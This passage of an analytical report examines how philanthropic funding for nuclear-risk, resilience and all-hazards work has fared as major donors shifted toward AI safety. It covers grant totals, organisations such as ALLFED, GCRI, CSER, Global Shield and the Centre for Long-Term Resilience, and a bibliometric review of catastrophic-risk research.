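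That rate makes the shortage look worse than it was, because the call was open to individuals and newcomers and set no limit on the number of entries. The total value of the promising proposals is a better guide. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts it at more than $68 million, of which the consortium funded about 8 percent. Spread over the two years that a project could last, the promising proposals would have cost about $34 million a year, slightly more than Todd's estimate for all nuclear philanthropy. Funders who hope to attract more donors have some reason to be generous about what counts as promising. But even if only a quarter of that money would have been well spent, the consortium could have usefully tripled its awards.

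Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), published the same day, includes just under $3 million for eight of the consortium's projects, so adding the two headline totals would count that money twice. Together the announcements cover 24 grants worth about $10.7 million. Longview helped pay for ten of the twelve consortium projects, but it contributed at most about $2.4 million, because Carnegie and others paid the rest. In 2025 Longview gave an estimated $60 million to AI safety.

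A second call for proposals, offering up to $1 million per project, closed on 29 May 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) said to expect decisions in late autumn or winter. The consortium doesn't appear to have announced any by early December.

### How much of the new work is about AI?

AI could increase nuclear risk if it were used in command systems, the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. An AI tool might help start a war by accident if it mistook a harmless event for a launch, or pushed officials to decide before they had time to check. AI could also increase the risk outside these systems by helping one country find another's hidden missiles. The second country might then put its forces on higher alert, or fire its missiles early in a crisis for fear of losing them.

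Funders' plans give these problems a lot of attention. Longview's nuclear fund lists new military technologies first among its subjects, with a particular focus on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons. It seeks research on how these technologies affect command and control, escalation and the balance between rivals. The consortium's first call, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025), also put AI, space, cyber and quantum technologies first among its five areas. The second call had no separate area for technology and mentioned AI as one of several fields in which a nuclear crisis might spread.

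The grants themselves contain much less AI. Sorted by their titles and short descriptions, the consortium's first twelve look like this:

| Subject | Awards | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and conflict in space | 3 | $1.36m | 25% |
| Emerging technologies and US–China competition | 1 | $0.39m | 7% |
| AI as a tool for modelling escalation | 1 | $0.45m | 8% |
| Deterrence, crisis talks, effects of war, China's arsenal | 7 | $3.24m | 60% |

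None of the twelve titles mentions AI. Five of the projects involve new technology or space, and only one uses AI, to simulate how a conflict might escalate and test ways of calming it. One of Carnegie's own twelve grants is plainly about AI. It gives the Institute for Security and Technology $400,000, under 4 percent of the $10.7 million, to teach nuclear and AI specialists about each other's fields. Adding the escalation model and the emerging-technologies project brings the share to about 12 percent. None of the 24 projects is described as being about AI in command systems, although a war game or a study of deterrence could easily include it.

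AI takes up far more of the general catastrophic-risk advocates' work. Longview Philanthropy says it has only two grantmaking programmes, one for AI and one for nuclear weapons. It also runs a fund for donors who want to reduce catastrophic risks without choosing one. That fund made six grants in 2025, and the work described in Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* all concerned AI, including US-China talks on AI and arms control. A donor who wants to fund ordinary nuclear policy work through Longview has to choose the nuclear fund.

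The Future of Life Institute has approached nuclear issues mostly through AI. For example, it funded a project at the Federation of American Scientists in which one of the six roundtables dealt with nuclear command and stability. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) describes a wider programme on international law and security that includes both military AI and weapons of mass destruction.

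Founders Pledge kept more of its nuclear work separate from AI. Its *Reducing global catastrophic risks* describes $250,000 for a new dialogue between American, Russian and Chinese experts and $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun. That research would be just as useful if armies did not use AI. Founders Pledge also paid to add AI to a course for arms control negotiators.

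Some nuclear specialists raise AI themselves. Outrider (2026), a foundation that supports reporting on nuclear weapons, listed AI first among the themes of a conference for journalists and screenwriters, ahead of health, the environment and outer space. Carnegie Corporation of New York renewed its support for a series of opinion pieces on nuclear weapons in the *New York Times*. In *The New York Times Company* (2025), it lists the link between nuclear weapons and AI as one topic, along with undersea navigation and the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. These organisations would have had reason to look at AI even if no donor had asked, because armed forces are starting to use it.

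### After New START

New START, the last major arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026, a week after the consortium announced its first awards. Longview does not mention any negotiations for a successor. The world still has a little over 12,000 nuclear weapons, according to Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026).

Another $15 million a year in grants to think tanks wouldn't have removed the obstacles to extending or replacing the treaty. In June 2022, Toma gave the exact expiry date, noted that the treaty could not be extended again and saw no prospect of a replacement while Russia was at war in Ukraine. Axios reported in 2025 that President Trump was unlikely to negotiate a major treaty without China, which had broken off talks the year before over American arms sales to Taiwan.

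The stronger case for the funding is that governments sometimes become willing to act suddenly, and then need a plan that has already been worked out. One commenter on Todd's post credited MacArthur with supporting the programmes that led to the Nunn-Lugar Act, the American law that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. But Persbo and Seyle quoted Mitchel Wallerstein, a vice president of MacArthur, who observed in 2001 that many analysts doubted private funding had much to do with the end of the Cold War. Both could be right, since a foundation can help write a good law without having caused the political change that made it possible.

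This kind of preparation depends on keeping experts employed through years when little seems to happen. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" after MacArthur left. A two-year grant can pay for a study, but it gives a young physicist little reason to choose a career in arms control.

Little of the new money is specifically for a successor to New START. Longview's fund lists arms control after New START as its second priority. Among the 24 grants announced in January 2026, the clearest support for contact between American and Russian experts was Carnegie's $350,000 for unofficial talks run by the National Academy of Sciences. Princeton received $800,000, the largest grant on either list, for scientific work that includes arms control. Several of the consortium's awards concerned China or weapons in orbit, which any future treaty would probably have to address.

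Officials will still listen to nuclear experts who don't talk about AI. In September 2025 a bipartisan task force of former senior officials, convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and its partners, published a strategy to stop more countries, including American allies, from getting nuclear weapons. NTI (2026) reported that it and its partners had briefed senators, senior American officials, the EU, NATO, and people in Paris and London. But officials' interest doesn't by itself bring in funding for the next project, as ORCG found in Latin America. Applicants to the consortium's second round wrote their proposals after New START expired, so that round will show what the consortium's members want to fund now that the treaty is gone.

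## What happened to resilience and all-hazards work

Resilience is a society's ability to keep people alive and recover after a catastrophe. Researchers in this field study how to feed people after a nuclear war, how to keep water and electricity running if industry fails, and how to get governments to plan for disasters far worse than the ones they are used to. There are far fewer of these researchers than people in nuclear policy groups working to prevent a war.

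Fires after a nuclear war, or a huge volcanic eruption, could fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight and cool the planet for years. *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience* (JuanGarcia, 2025) gives middle estimates of the loss in crop yields after a full-scale war between NATO and Russia: about 35 percent from the colder climate and about 20 percent from shortages of farm supplies. If the second loss applies to what is left after the first, farmers would harvest 0.65 × 0.80, or 52 percent, of a normal crop. Trade would also break down widely, so countries that import their food might have much less than half of their normal supply.

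ALLFED looks for ways to fill that gap. Farmers could plant hardier crops and clear more land, governments could redirect grain from livestock and biofuel to people, and factories could grow protein from microbes. Other disasters would stop machinery without changing the climate. For example, a pandemic could keep power station workers at home, or a cyberattack could shut down the grid. ALLFED studies how to protect essential workers in these cases, and what households could build for themselves if services still failed.

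Work on national risk registers is less technical. Jehn, Engler and colleagues noted in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025) that the charts governments use to rank hazards can hide how much worse a global catastrophe would be than an ordinary disaster. If the top category begins at 1,000 deaths, for example, a bad flood and a nuclear winter both fall into it. Most government agencies also deal with specific hazards, so no agency is clearly responsible for a catastrophe that cuts across them. The American law of 2022 led to one broad assessment, published by the RAND Corporation in 2024, which covered AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Jehn and colleagues hoped that advocates elsewhere could use it to argue for similar assessments, since many countries still leave such risks out.

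### Why few other donors pay for it

Donors who care about food have more urgent needs to fund. According to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the number of people in acute hunger has tripled since 2016 to nearly 300 million, while humanitarian funding for food has fallen back toward its 2016 level, leaving little more than a third as much money per hungry person. Only 5 percent of the relevant funding supports food production, although up to 80 percent of people in acute hunger live in the countryside. Aid agencies that can't afford seed for this year are unlikely to fund research on farming after a nuclear war. JuanGarcia added that some funders were busy with the gap in global health left by USAID, the American aid agency.

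Donors who care about catastrophes tend to organise their giving by hazard, which suits resilience work poorly. For example, a group might plan temporary housing and air filters for power station workers so that a pandemic doesn't cut off the electricity that the food supply depends on. That project involves disease, energy and food. JuanGarcia thought ALLFED's work was too cross-cutting for funders' categories of AI, biosecurity and climate. Open Philanthropy listed no priority for general resilience outside AI and biosecurity. Founders Pledge came somewhat closer, with research on limiting damage after nuclear deterrence fails, but that research was about stopping the fighting.

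Companies have little reason to pay either, because most of these plans, such as those for rationing grain or burying water pipes, have no use until the disaster happens. A few could earn money before then. Stephen Luby, a public health physician at Stanford, is helping to design a bioreactor that turns waste methane into protein for fish farms. He told Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, that if the process became efficient and profitable, producers could scale it up in a food shortage.

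### ALLFED

David Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded ALLFED in 2017, and for years SFF supplied most of its money. At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that it would receive far less than it expected. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger (2025) attributed this to a shift in SFF's priorities toward AI safety. He asked for $800,000 during 2025 and warned that without it ALLFED would have to halve its budget and make large staff cuts in June. If the $800,000 was about the size of the budget cut, ALLFED had been spending about $1.6 million a year.

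The appeal evidently fell well short. ALLFED reduced its team in June, and by November JuanGarcia reported that it had halved its staff and programmes. SFF's own round that year added only $30,000.

This is probably the clearest case of a funder's turn to AI shrinking work on another risk. FTX had collapsed and MacArthur had left the field, but SFF was still giving away tens of millions of dollars a year, nearly all of it to groups other than ALLFED. The explanation comes from ALLFED, which was trying to raise money at the time, but it fits SFF's published grants. ALLFED was already vulnerable because it relied so heavily on one donor.

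Denkenberger thought AI safety should get more money than resilience in total, but that an extra dollar for resilience was still competitive with one for AI safety. According to both the appeal and ORCG's emergency call, AI could make other disasters more likely, including attacks on the power grid that would disrupt the food supply. One reader suggested preparing AI alignment researchers to survive a nuclear war so they could continue their work. Denkenberger replied that it would make sense for more of them to live outside NATO cities.

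ALLFED still released 16 research papers in 2025 and summarised their findings in its highlights for the year (ALLFED, 2025). One study found that moving cold-tolerant crops to places where they would still grow could roughly double world food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. Another estimated that a war between the United States and Russia might destroy 3 percent of the world's industrial infrastructure but reduce industrial output by as much as 25 percent, because factories elsewhere would run out of parts and materials. A third mapped where frost could reach buried water pipes and estimated that up to nine million kilometres of urban pipe might freeze, cutting supplies to more than two billion people in 92 countries.

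ALLFED's researchers showed that people could convert a household oven into a wood-burning stove, and studied how to generate electricity with a modified car that runs on gas from burning wood.

The policy team also stayed active, working with federal bodies in Australia, making contact with Japanese policymakers through the University of Tokyo, and starting a project in the United States with money from Longview Philanthropy. ALLFED moved some employees into other roles when it cut the team, and it has always relied heavily on volunteers, who don't leave when a grant ends. It nearly halved its outside accounting costs by becoming an independent charity. These things help explain how ALLFED had such a productive year on half the budget, though the timing of publication explains more.

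What ALLFED lost shows up better in the list of projects it couldn't pay for. JuanGarcia published these estimates in November 2025.

| Project | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Research on surviving a nuclear war that also destroys infrastructure | $80,000 |
| Plans to protect vital sectors in an extreme pandemic | $80,000 |
| Student project on ventilation during a pandemic | $30,000 |
| Food resilience strategy for Australia | $90,000–130,000 |
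| Regional preparedness in Southeast Asia | $90,000–140,000 |
| EU policy on critical infrastructure | $60,000–80,000 |
| Campaign for air quality standards that would increase stocks of ultraviolet lamps | $80,000–120,000 |
| Student projects on using cars for emergency power | $30,000 |
| Growth chamber experiments on crops in a nuclear winter | $100,000 |
| Field pilot of crops under similar conditions | $200,000–600,000 |
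| Total | $840,000–1,390,000 |

The last two entries are important despite their place at the end of the list, because most of ALLFED's findings come from models, and nobody can be sure how a potato variety will cope with a dim, cold summer until someone grows it in one. Even at the highest estimate, the whole list would cost about 0.4 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in August 2026 alone.

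ALLFED's position improved in 2026, when SFF's main round included $562,000 for it. In November ALLFED had estimated that it needed about $400,000 beyond what it expected from major funders to keep its core team and most important projects for a year. The grant would cover that and leave enough for the first two projects in the table, unless ALLFED was already counting on the SFF money, in which case some of the gap may remain. ALLFED doesn't appear to have published a staff count or budget for 2026, so it is hard to tell whether it has started to rebuild.

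### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

GCRI shrank even more, but for less obvious reasons. It had five core staff at its peak in 2021 and 2022, but by the end of 2024 only its director, Seth Baum, was left.

In GCRI's 2024 annual report, Baum wrote that the institute had faced a "siloed environment" in which people were more interested in work on particular risks than in its cross-risk agenda. This fits ALLFED's trouble with funders' categories. But Baum also took full responsibility for GCRI's size and wrote that it could have done a lot differently. He had spent much of the year on changes he thought he should have made long before. He did not blame AI in particular, since a donor who would fund only pandemic work would have been no more useful to GCRI than one who would fund only AI.

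Tony Barrett, GCRI's co-founder and director of research, was the last to leave. In late 2024 he took a job at the National Risk Management Center, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had made jointly responsible for the national assessment of catastrophic risks. He stayed on at GCRI as a "Senior Advisor", which sounds like an unpaid role. His move gave a government office concerned with national risks someone who had studied them for 13 years. Baum's report doesn't explain the other three departures, so money's role in them is uncertain.

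GCRI considered disbanding. Baum decided to carry on because he thought the field needed an independent institute that could compare risks and notice when a measure against one would make another worse. In 2024 GCRI still produced five publications, including a survey of 168 scientists on the origin of COVID-19, and gave career advice to 23 people. Although GCRI had only one staff member, outside co-authors and fellows made much of this possible.

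Since then GCRI has changed direction, though not toward AI. Baum (2026) lists 12 items from 2026, of which only two are mainly about AI. Five are about democracy and catastrophic risk. Others deal with the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and an August report by Baum and four colleagues examines how armed forces increase or reduce catastrophic risks.

Baum came to think that experts like him had contributed to the decline of American democracy by giving neutral advice directly to officials, which left citizens out and built no political support for the policies. He now wants experts to help organise citizens, and cites the 1980s campaigns for nuclear arms control as a success. This conclusion is unusual in a field that mostly seeks meetings with officials, and it would be hard for one person to act on, since a public campaign takes far more people than a policy paper.

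### Oxford and Cambridge

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford closed on 16 April 2024, during the AI boom but not because of it. In its closing statement, FHI blamed growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy, which it belonged to. The faculty had frozen FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

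Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a project at the institute (FHI) that had forecast the spread of COVID-19 and that its staff wanted to extend to the whole world. Donors offered money for the expansion, but the university's procedures made the grant too hard to accept. Staff coined "the Oxford" as a unit of administrative effort, equal to the 308 emails they had read and written to get one small grant into their account. Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor, asked the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but according to staff, the university reacted badly to the request.

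But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work at FHI, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The faculty valued papers in leading philosophy journals, while FHI valued ideas that might change the world and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a senior colleague, resigned in 2021 with a letter that praised the director, Nick Bostrom, as a thinker but criticised his management and neglect of relations with the university. The Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* reported that Anders Sandberg, another senior researcher, complained of "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". But he also compared the institute to a fish that had grown too big for its hole in the reef, in a passage reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. Oxford never gave a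 detailed public explanation for closing FHI.

The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute was only partly a loss to resilience work. The institute had studied refuges and pandemics, but AI had become one of its main subjects a decade before it closed. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) began as a book about catastrophic risks in general, before AI grew from the subject of one chapter into the subject of the whole book.

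CSER, the Cambridge centre, has lasted better and still works on several risks. Its current size is unclear. CSER's *About us* gives a full-time team of 14, while a separate university list, CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, has 18 names, or 13 without the affiliates and visitors. Both are undated, and the university list leaves out S. M. Amadae, who became director in March 2025. Neither figure can confirm the view of one commenter on Jacco Rubens's funding tally that CSER had shrunk.

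More recent evidence suggests that CSER is growing, at least as a teaching centre. In 2025 it started a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience. The first class, which graduated in July 2026, had about 30 students from 14 countries, Feder reported. The centre plans to admit its first PhD students in 2027. The University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)* advertisement lists the course's main areas as AI, geopolitics and nuclear risks, pandemics and health security, and disaster risk. CSER has also published an open textbook and course on nuclear weapons.

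The degree gave CSER a reason to hire. It advertised for two people to lead the course on four-year contracts in the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024), and later for another assistant professor to start by September 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertises a post on a programme to connect researchers with civil servants and the public, funded by UKRI, the British government's research funder. Public grants and students' fees don't depend on what Jaan Tallinn or Coefficient Giving thinks about AI. However, a lecturer who spends the term teaching and marking has less time to brief a ministry, and a four-year contract doesn't provide long-term job security.

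### Is the research still growing?

Resilience and all-hazards work looks healthier in the research literature than in the organisations' budgets. On 3 July 2024 Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found 3,437 documents that used the term "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They grouped the documents by shared references, since papers that cite many of the same sources are probably about similar things. A shared reference counted for less if many other papers also cited it. After dropping documents with little connection to the rest, and groups about something else (such as the "existential risk" an illness poses to one patient), they had 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

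| Cluster | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, methods and the case for studying these risks |
| Artificial intelligence | Extinction, nearer-term harms, ethics of digital minds |
| Climate change | Routes to catastrophe and the risks of emergency responses |
| Governance | International rules, innovation, geoengineering |
| Pandemics | Public health policy, especially lessons from COVID-19 |
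| Transhumanism | Changing human abilities, and how that affects the risks |
| Global resilience and food security | Loss of sunlight or infrastructure, alternative foods, island refuges |
| Risk management and mitigation | Crises that spread between connected systems |
| Reasoning and risk | Bias and judgement about extreme events |
| Emerging biotechnologies | Possible uses and misuses of engineered life |

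The number of documents rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the largest subject, usually making up about a quarter of each year's publications. If that share applied in both years, the non-AI total rose from seven or eight to more than 110. The yearly counts include some irrelevant documents, but a separate collection that researchers sorted by hand showed the same trend. The resilience and food cluster began only in 2015, and each cluster's share stayed fairly stable after that. Work on other risks was therefore still growing when ChatGPT appeared, and AI had not displaced it in the journals by 2023.

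The counts probably understate AI's share of the field's effort. AI safety researchers publish much of their technical work on forums, which OpenAlex doesn't cover, and papers in every other cluster discuss AI to some extent. But the search missed plenty of work on other risks too. Nuclear war has no separate cluster, largely because nuclear specialists built their own literature long before anyone spoke of global catastrophic risk. The search even missed Jehn's own study of seaweed farming after a nuclear war, because the study used neither search term.

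Jehn has written several papers with ALLFED, and both Denkenberger and Baum commented on drafts of the review, so the group had some interest in showing a healthy field outside AI. The review's data and code are public, so the counts are easy to check. Open Philanthropy paid for the work, although it had no programme for general resilience.

The larger problem is that the search took place about five months before ALLFED heard that its main source of money was drying up. Even in a newer search, the change would take time to show up, because papers appear long after the grants that fund them. Researchers first have to build a model, write up the results and go through peer review, which may require further work. Jehn and colleagues' own review appeared more than a year after they downloaded their data.

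ALLFED's record shows the same delay. It submitted 16 papers in 2024, when it still had its full team, and released 16 in 2025, while cutting that team in half. At least one of the 2025 papers, the study of industrial collapse after a nuclear war, was already circulating as a preprint in 2024. Papers can also appear after their authors have left. Strong publication output in 2025 therefore mostly reflects funding from 2023 and 2024.

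Any future decline could be steep, because a small group of authors produced most of the resilience and food cluster. The two people with the most publications across all the clusters were Baum and Denkenberger, whose organisations had lost four of five core staff and half a budget. Losing three or four researchers would hardly affect the count of AI papers, but it could remove a large part of each year's work on food after a catastrophe. Rerunning the search in 2027 or 2028 should show whether that has happened.

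## Which groups still work across all catastrophic risks

A group can keep calling itself a catastrophic-risk organisation long after most of its staff have moved to AI work. Three questions help show whether it still works across risks. Does it have paid staff working on at least two risks other than AI? Does it ask governments for measures that help against several kinds of catastrophe? Does it have funding that isn't tied to AI?

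The answers involve some judgement. Someone who works on all-hazards planning counts toward the first question because the job covers several risks, but someone who studies only how AI could help build a pathogen doesn't. A general grant from a donor who cares mostly about AI counts as untied money, although a group that ignored AI might not get a second grant. The test shows only that the work exists, so a group could pass on all three questions and still spend most of its budget on AI.

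| Group | Staff on two risks besides AI | Cross-hazard requests to governments | Money not tied to AI | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Shield | Yes, counting all-hazards work | Yes | Yes, but future funding unclear | July 2026 |
| ALLFED | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2026 |
| CSER | Yes | Some | Yes | 2026 |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Unclear | Yes | Yes | July 2026 |
| GCRI | One person covers everything | Some | Unclear | August 2026 |
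| Council on Strategic Risks | Yes | Unclear | Yes | About 2025 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Biosecurity only | None evident since 2024 | Yes | July 2026 |
| Founders Pledge's fund | Unclear | No, it funds other groups | Yes | October 2026 |
| Simon Institute | Unclear | Yes, in 2023 | Unclear | 2025 |
| ORCG | Not securely | Yes | Too little to plan on | 2025 |

Only Global Shield and ALLFED meet all three criteria, and ALLFED halved its staff in 2025. CSER comes close, but much of its recent growth is in teaching. Several other groups cover two or three risks but don't ask governments for anything that would help against all of them.

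### Global Shield

Global Shield, based in Washington, calls itself the first international advocacy organisation devoted to reducing global catastrophic risk, and seeks policies on every form of it. The group nearly ran out of money before it launched. In *Reducing global risks*, Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, says it then provided $550,000 from six of its members and its own catastrophic-risk fund.

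Open Philanthropy gave Global Shield $2.32 million for two years of work, starting in the United States and Australia, and lists the grant under AI. *Global Shield Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* names biosecurity as a second focus area, so Global Shield could spend money from an AI budget on other risks. Who will pay for that work after the two years is less clear.

One commenter on an effective altruism forum listed Global Shield with ORCG, Good Ancestors and others that "had to pivot to approximately all AI work". The commenter admitted to a bias because of a connection with ALLFED. Global Shield's work on NATO in 2026 contradicts the claim, although its work in Australia gives it some support.

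Global Shield employs a director of NATO policy, Jobe Solomon, who formerly held senior posts at the Pentagon. According to his profile on the website of RUSI, a British defence think tank, he works to turn NATO members' resilience commitments into enforceable standards. Those commitments come from Article 3 of the NATO treaty, which covers each country's own ability to withstand an attack. NATO now takes this to include protecting infrastructure, securing energy supplies and keeping government and essential services running.

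Hundreds of billions of dollars a year could depend on how NATO defines resilience. In 2025 its members, which produce about half of the world's output, agreed to invest up to 1.5 percent of GDP by 2035 in infrastructure, networks, civil preparedness, innovation and the defence industry, but they gave little guidance on what counts.

Solomon warned in RUSI's *From Tehran to Brussels* (2026) that governments could meet the target by relabelling existing spending. Some governments had counted border security and military pensions toward NATO's earlier target of 2 percent of GDP for defence. Sweden was considering whether to count its military aid to Ukraine, worth more than $10.6 billion, as resilience spending. Solomon wanted NATO to publish clear rules, reserve part of its innovation funds for resilience, and steer national spending toward its seven basic requirements for civil preparedness,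 much as it already sets targets for military capabilities.

AI appears in one sentence of the article, as a technology that makes it easier for small groups to cause catastrophic harm. The rest is about the war in Iran, fuel and fertiliser supplies, migration, COVID-19 and the weaknesses that such shocks expose. An organisation working almost entirely on AI seems unlikely to publish such an article.

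Global Shield, a small charity, also found more influential allies. On 14 July 2026, four associations representing Europe's telecommunications, water, electricity and hospital sectors welcomed the 1.5 percent commitment and warned that it must not become "an accounting exercise". Eurelectric's *Joint Critical Infrastructure Statement on NATO Resilience* (2026) lists Solomon as the contact for inquiries, which suggests that Global Shield helped organise the statement, although it did not sign it. The associations' members stand to receive some of the money, so they have their own reasons to support the campaign.

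Most of this spending would prepare countries for disasters much smaller than a nuclear winter. A backup generator at a waterworks is useful in a war, a cyberattack or a pandemic that keeps staff at home, but it won't help produce food during several years of weak sunlight. NATO resilience still counts as all-hazards work, and governments have already promised to pay for it.

### Global Shield in Australia

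AI is much more prominent in Global Shield's Australian work. In August 2025 the Australian government asked for advice on the next stage of its cybersecurity strategy. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs' Consultation on Horizon 2* (2025) begins by describing the group's approach as all-hazards, with a particular focus on emerging technologies and critical infrastructure. It then lists six technology trends, all about AI, and five strategic factors, four of them about AI.

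That count overstates the tilt a little, because any cybersecurity submission in 2025 would have discussed AI at length. Several recommendations would also help in other emergencies. One set covers Australia's "last resort" powers over critical infrastructure. If a serious incident threatens the country's stability or security, the government can demand information from operators and tell them what to do. In a serious cyber incident, it can also ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to intervene if the prime minister and defence minister agree.

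Global Shield Australia thought companies didn't know when or how the government might use these powers. It wanted the government to publish guidance, rehearse with industry, and plan for using the powers before a crisis as well as during one. An electricity company that had rehearsed such an order would be better prepared whether the cause was a faulty AI system, a foreign attack or a natural disaster.

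The submission also recommended that the government include catastrophic scenarios, such as simultaneous natural and geopolitical shocks, in its yearly review of risks to infrastructure. But other recommendations were specific to AI, such as building an Australian industry to certify AI systems in critical infrastructure. In 2026 the Lowy Institute's *AI danger no longer myth, it's called Mythos* credited Global Shield with proposing an accountability framework for AI.

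The commenter's description may therefore have been roughly right about the Australian branch, but it was wrong about Global Shield as a whole, at least by mid-2026. Outsiders cannot tell how the organisation's staff divide their time. The NATO work may also have begun after the comment, in which case Global Shield may have turned toward AI and later broadened again.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

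The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) received funding for its first full-time staff beyond the founders while Britain was working out its longer-term response to COVID-19. CLTR's *We are hiring for a Head of Biosecurity Policy* describes a plan to appoint one head of policy each for AI, biosecurity and risk management, as part of an expansion to six people. Risk management was CLTR's all-hazards work, since it dealt with how governments identify and plan for extreme risks of any kind.

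The three areas were no longer equal by May 2024, when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Team* listed 11 people. Three worked on AI policy, two on biosecurity and one on risk management, and the other five led or supported the organisation. These numbers understate AI's share of the work, because both biosecurity specialists, Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose, wrote a report on how AI might help someone develop a biological weapon. In *Report launch*, they argued that without careful study, people could exaggerate the danger or miss it.

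In early 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience still described its mission as making the world resilient to "extreme risks", and gave three priority areas. By June 2026, when it advertised for an operations manager, it had narrowed that mission to resilience to "extreme AI and biological risks". At about the same time, its *Operations Associate* listed two jobs, one in the AI policy unit and one in the biosecurity policy unit.

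These advertisements don't prove that CLTR closed its risk-management unit. The unit may not have needed an associate, or its work may have continued inside another team. But CLTR would probably have included volcanoes and long power failures in its mission if it still wanted officials to consult it about them. The unit had only one dedicated person in 2024, so a single departure could have ended the work.

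The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's biosecurity work seems to have grown. Its job advert *Biosecurity Policy Manager or Senior Biosecurity Policy Manager* offered up to £90,000 a year, with a deadline of 18 January 2026. Later that year, its advert *Biosecurity Fellowship Manager* offered a 12-month post reporting to an associate director of biosecurity, which suggests a unit of more than two people. Vacancies are an uneven guide because they show the jobs a group is trying to fill, not the people it already has, but these make it unlikely that AI work has taken over the whole organisation.

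CLTR's grants may help explain why it kept its biosecurity work but apparently ended its all-hazards work. Open Philanthropy funded CLTR under biosecurity, and none of the larger grants on public record was specifically for risk management. ALLFED had complained that cross-cutting work didn't fit funders' categories, and CLTR's new mission matches two of those categories exactly. CLTR may have had other reasons for changing its mission, such as a belief that AI and biology are the most dangerous risks.

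### The Global Challenges Foundation and Founders Pledge

The Global Challenges Foundation has kept a wider scope than most of the field and still publishes a yearly survey of risks. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the climate scientist Johan Rockström and Fatima Denton, who heads a UN University institute on Africa's natural resources, wrote about the stability of the Earth's climate and ecosystems, a subject that gets little attention from funders focused on AI.

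The survey also has readers who see AI as one problem among many. In a review, Lopez-Claros and Miller (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, illustrated the state of the world with three measures, none of them about AI:

- There were about 60 active conflicts, more than at any time since the Second World War.
- Humanity had crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries", which are limits meant to keep the Earth's natural systems stable.
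- The Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger of global catastrophe, stood at 89 seconds to midnight.

The Global Challenges Foundation has its own money, so it doesn't have to follow other donors. It was still active in mid-2026, when it sent out the July edition of the newsletter offered in its *Stay informed on global risks*. Outside experts write much of the foundation's survey, though, so the survey is weak evidence of what the foundation's own staff do all year.

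Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) describes the organisation's catastrophic-risk fund as taking an "all-hazards approach", but the programme is more selective than that phrase suggests. Founders Pledge means that the fund can support projects that fall between donors who specialise in AI, biology or a particular region. This is different from funding stockpiles and emergency plans that work in many kinds of disaster, and none of the fund's ten grants in 2025 was mainly for such preparation.

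| Main subject of the fund's 2025 grants | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4 | $540,000 | 32% |
| AI and biosecurity together | 2 | $350,000 | 21% |
| AI in arms control | 1 | $100,000 | 6% |
| Nuclear weapons and war | 3 | $690,000 | 41% |

Seven of the ten grants, with 59 percent of the money, were therefore at least partly about AI. The nuclear grants kept the fund from focusing only on AI, but it supported no biosecurity work that year without an AI component. None of the grants were for climate change because Founders Pledge has a separate fund for it.

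These grants all address rivalry between great powers. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* argues that the United States, China and other powers must cooperate to manage dangerous technologies safely. Many of the grants pay for unofficial talks in which retired officials and other experts discuss subjects their governments can't easily raise. The focus on rivalry follows the same reasoning as Sepasspour, who traced different catastrophes to common causes. Global Shield's NATO campaign instead starts with the damage that different catastrophes have in common.

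Founders Pledge also funds coordination between these efforts. It gave $429,000 for a forum at the US National Academy of Sciences, where organisers of unofficial talks can meet twice a year with the officials who use them. Many groups run such talks with the United States, China and Russia, and officials had complained that they couldn't see who was discussing what. The forum covers extreme risks in general, so it is more clearly cross-risk work than most of the fund's 2025 grants.

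The fund has enough money to do more. Donors gave it $8.25 million in 2025, about three quarters of everything it had ever received, and it granted $1.68 million that year. It had $7.46 million available on 3 December 2025. ORCG had asked for only $55,000 that year to find out whether its work outside AI could continue, but much of the fund's money arrived late in the year. Founders Pledge reported that its total catastrophic-risk giving grew 277 percent in 2025.

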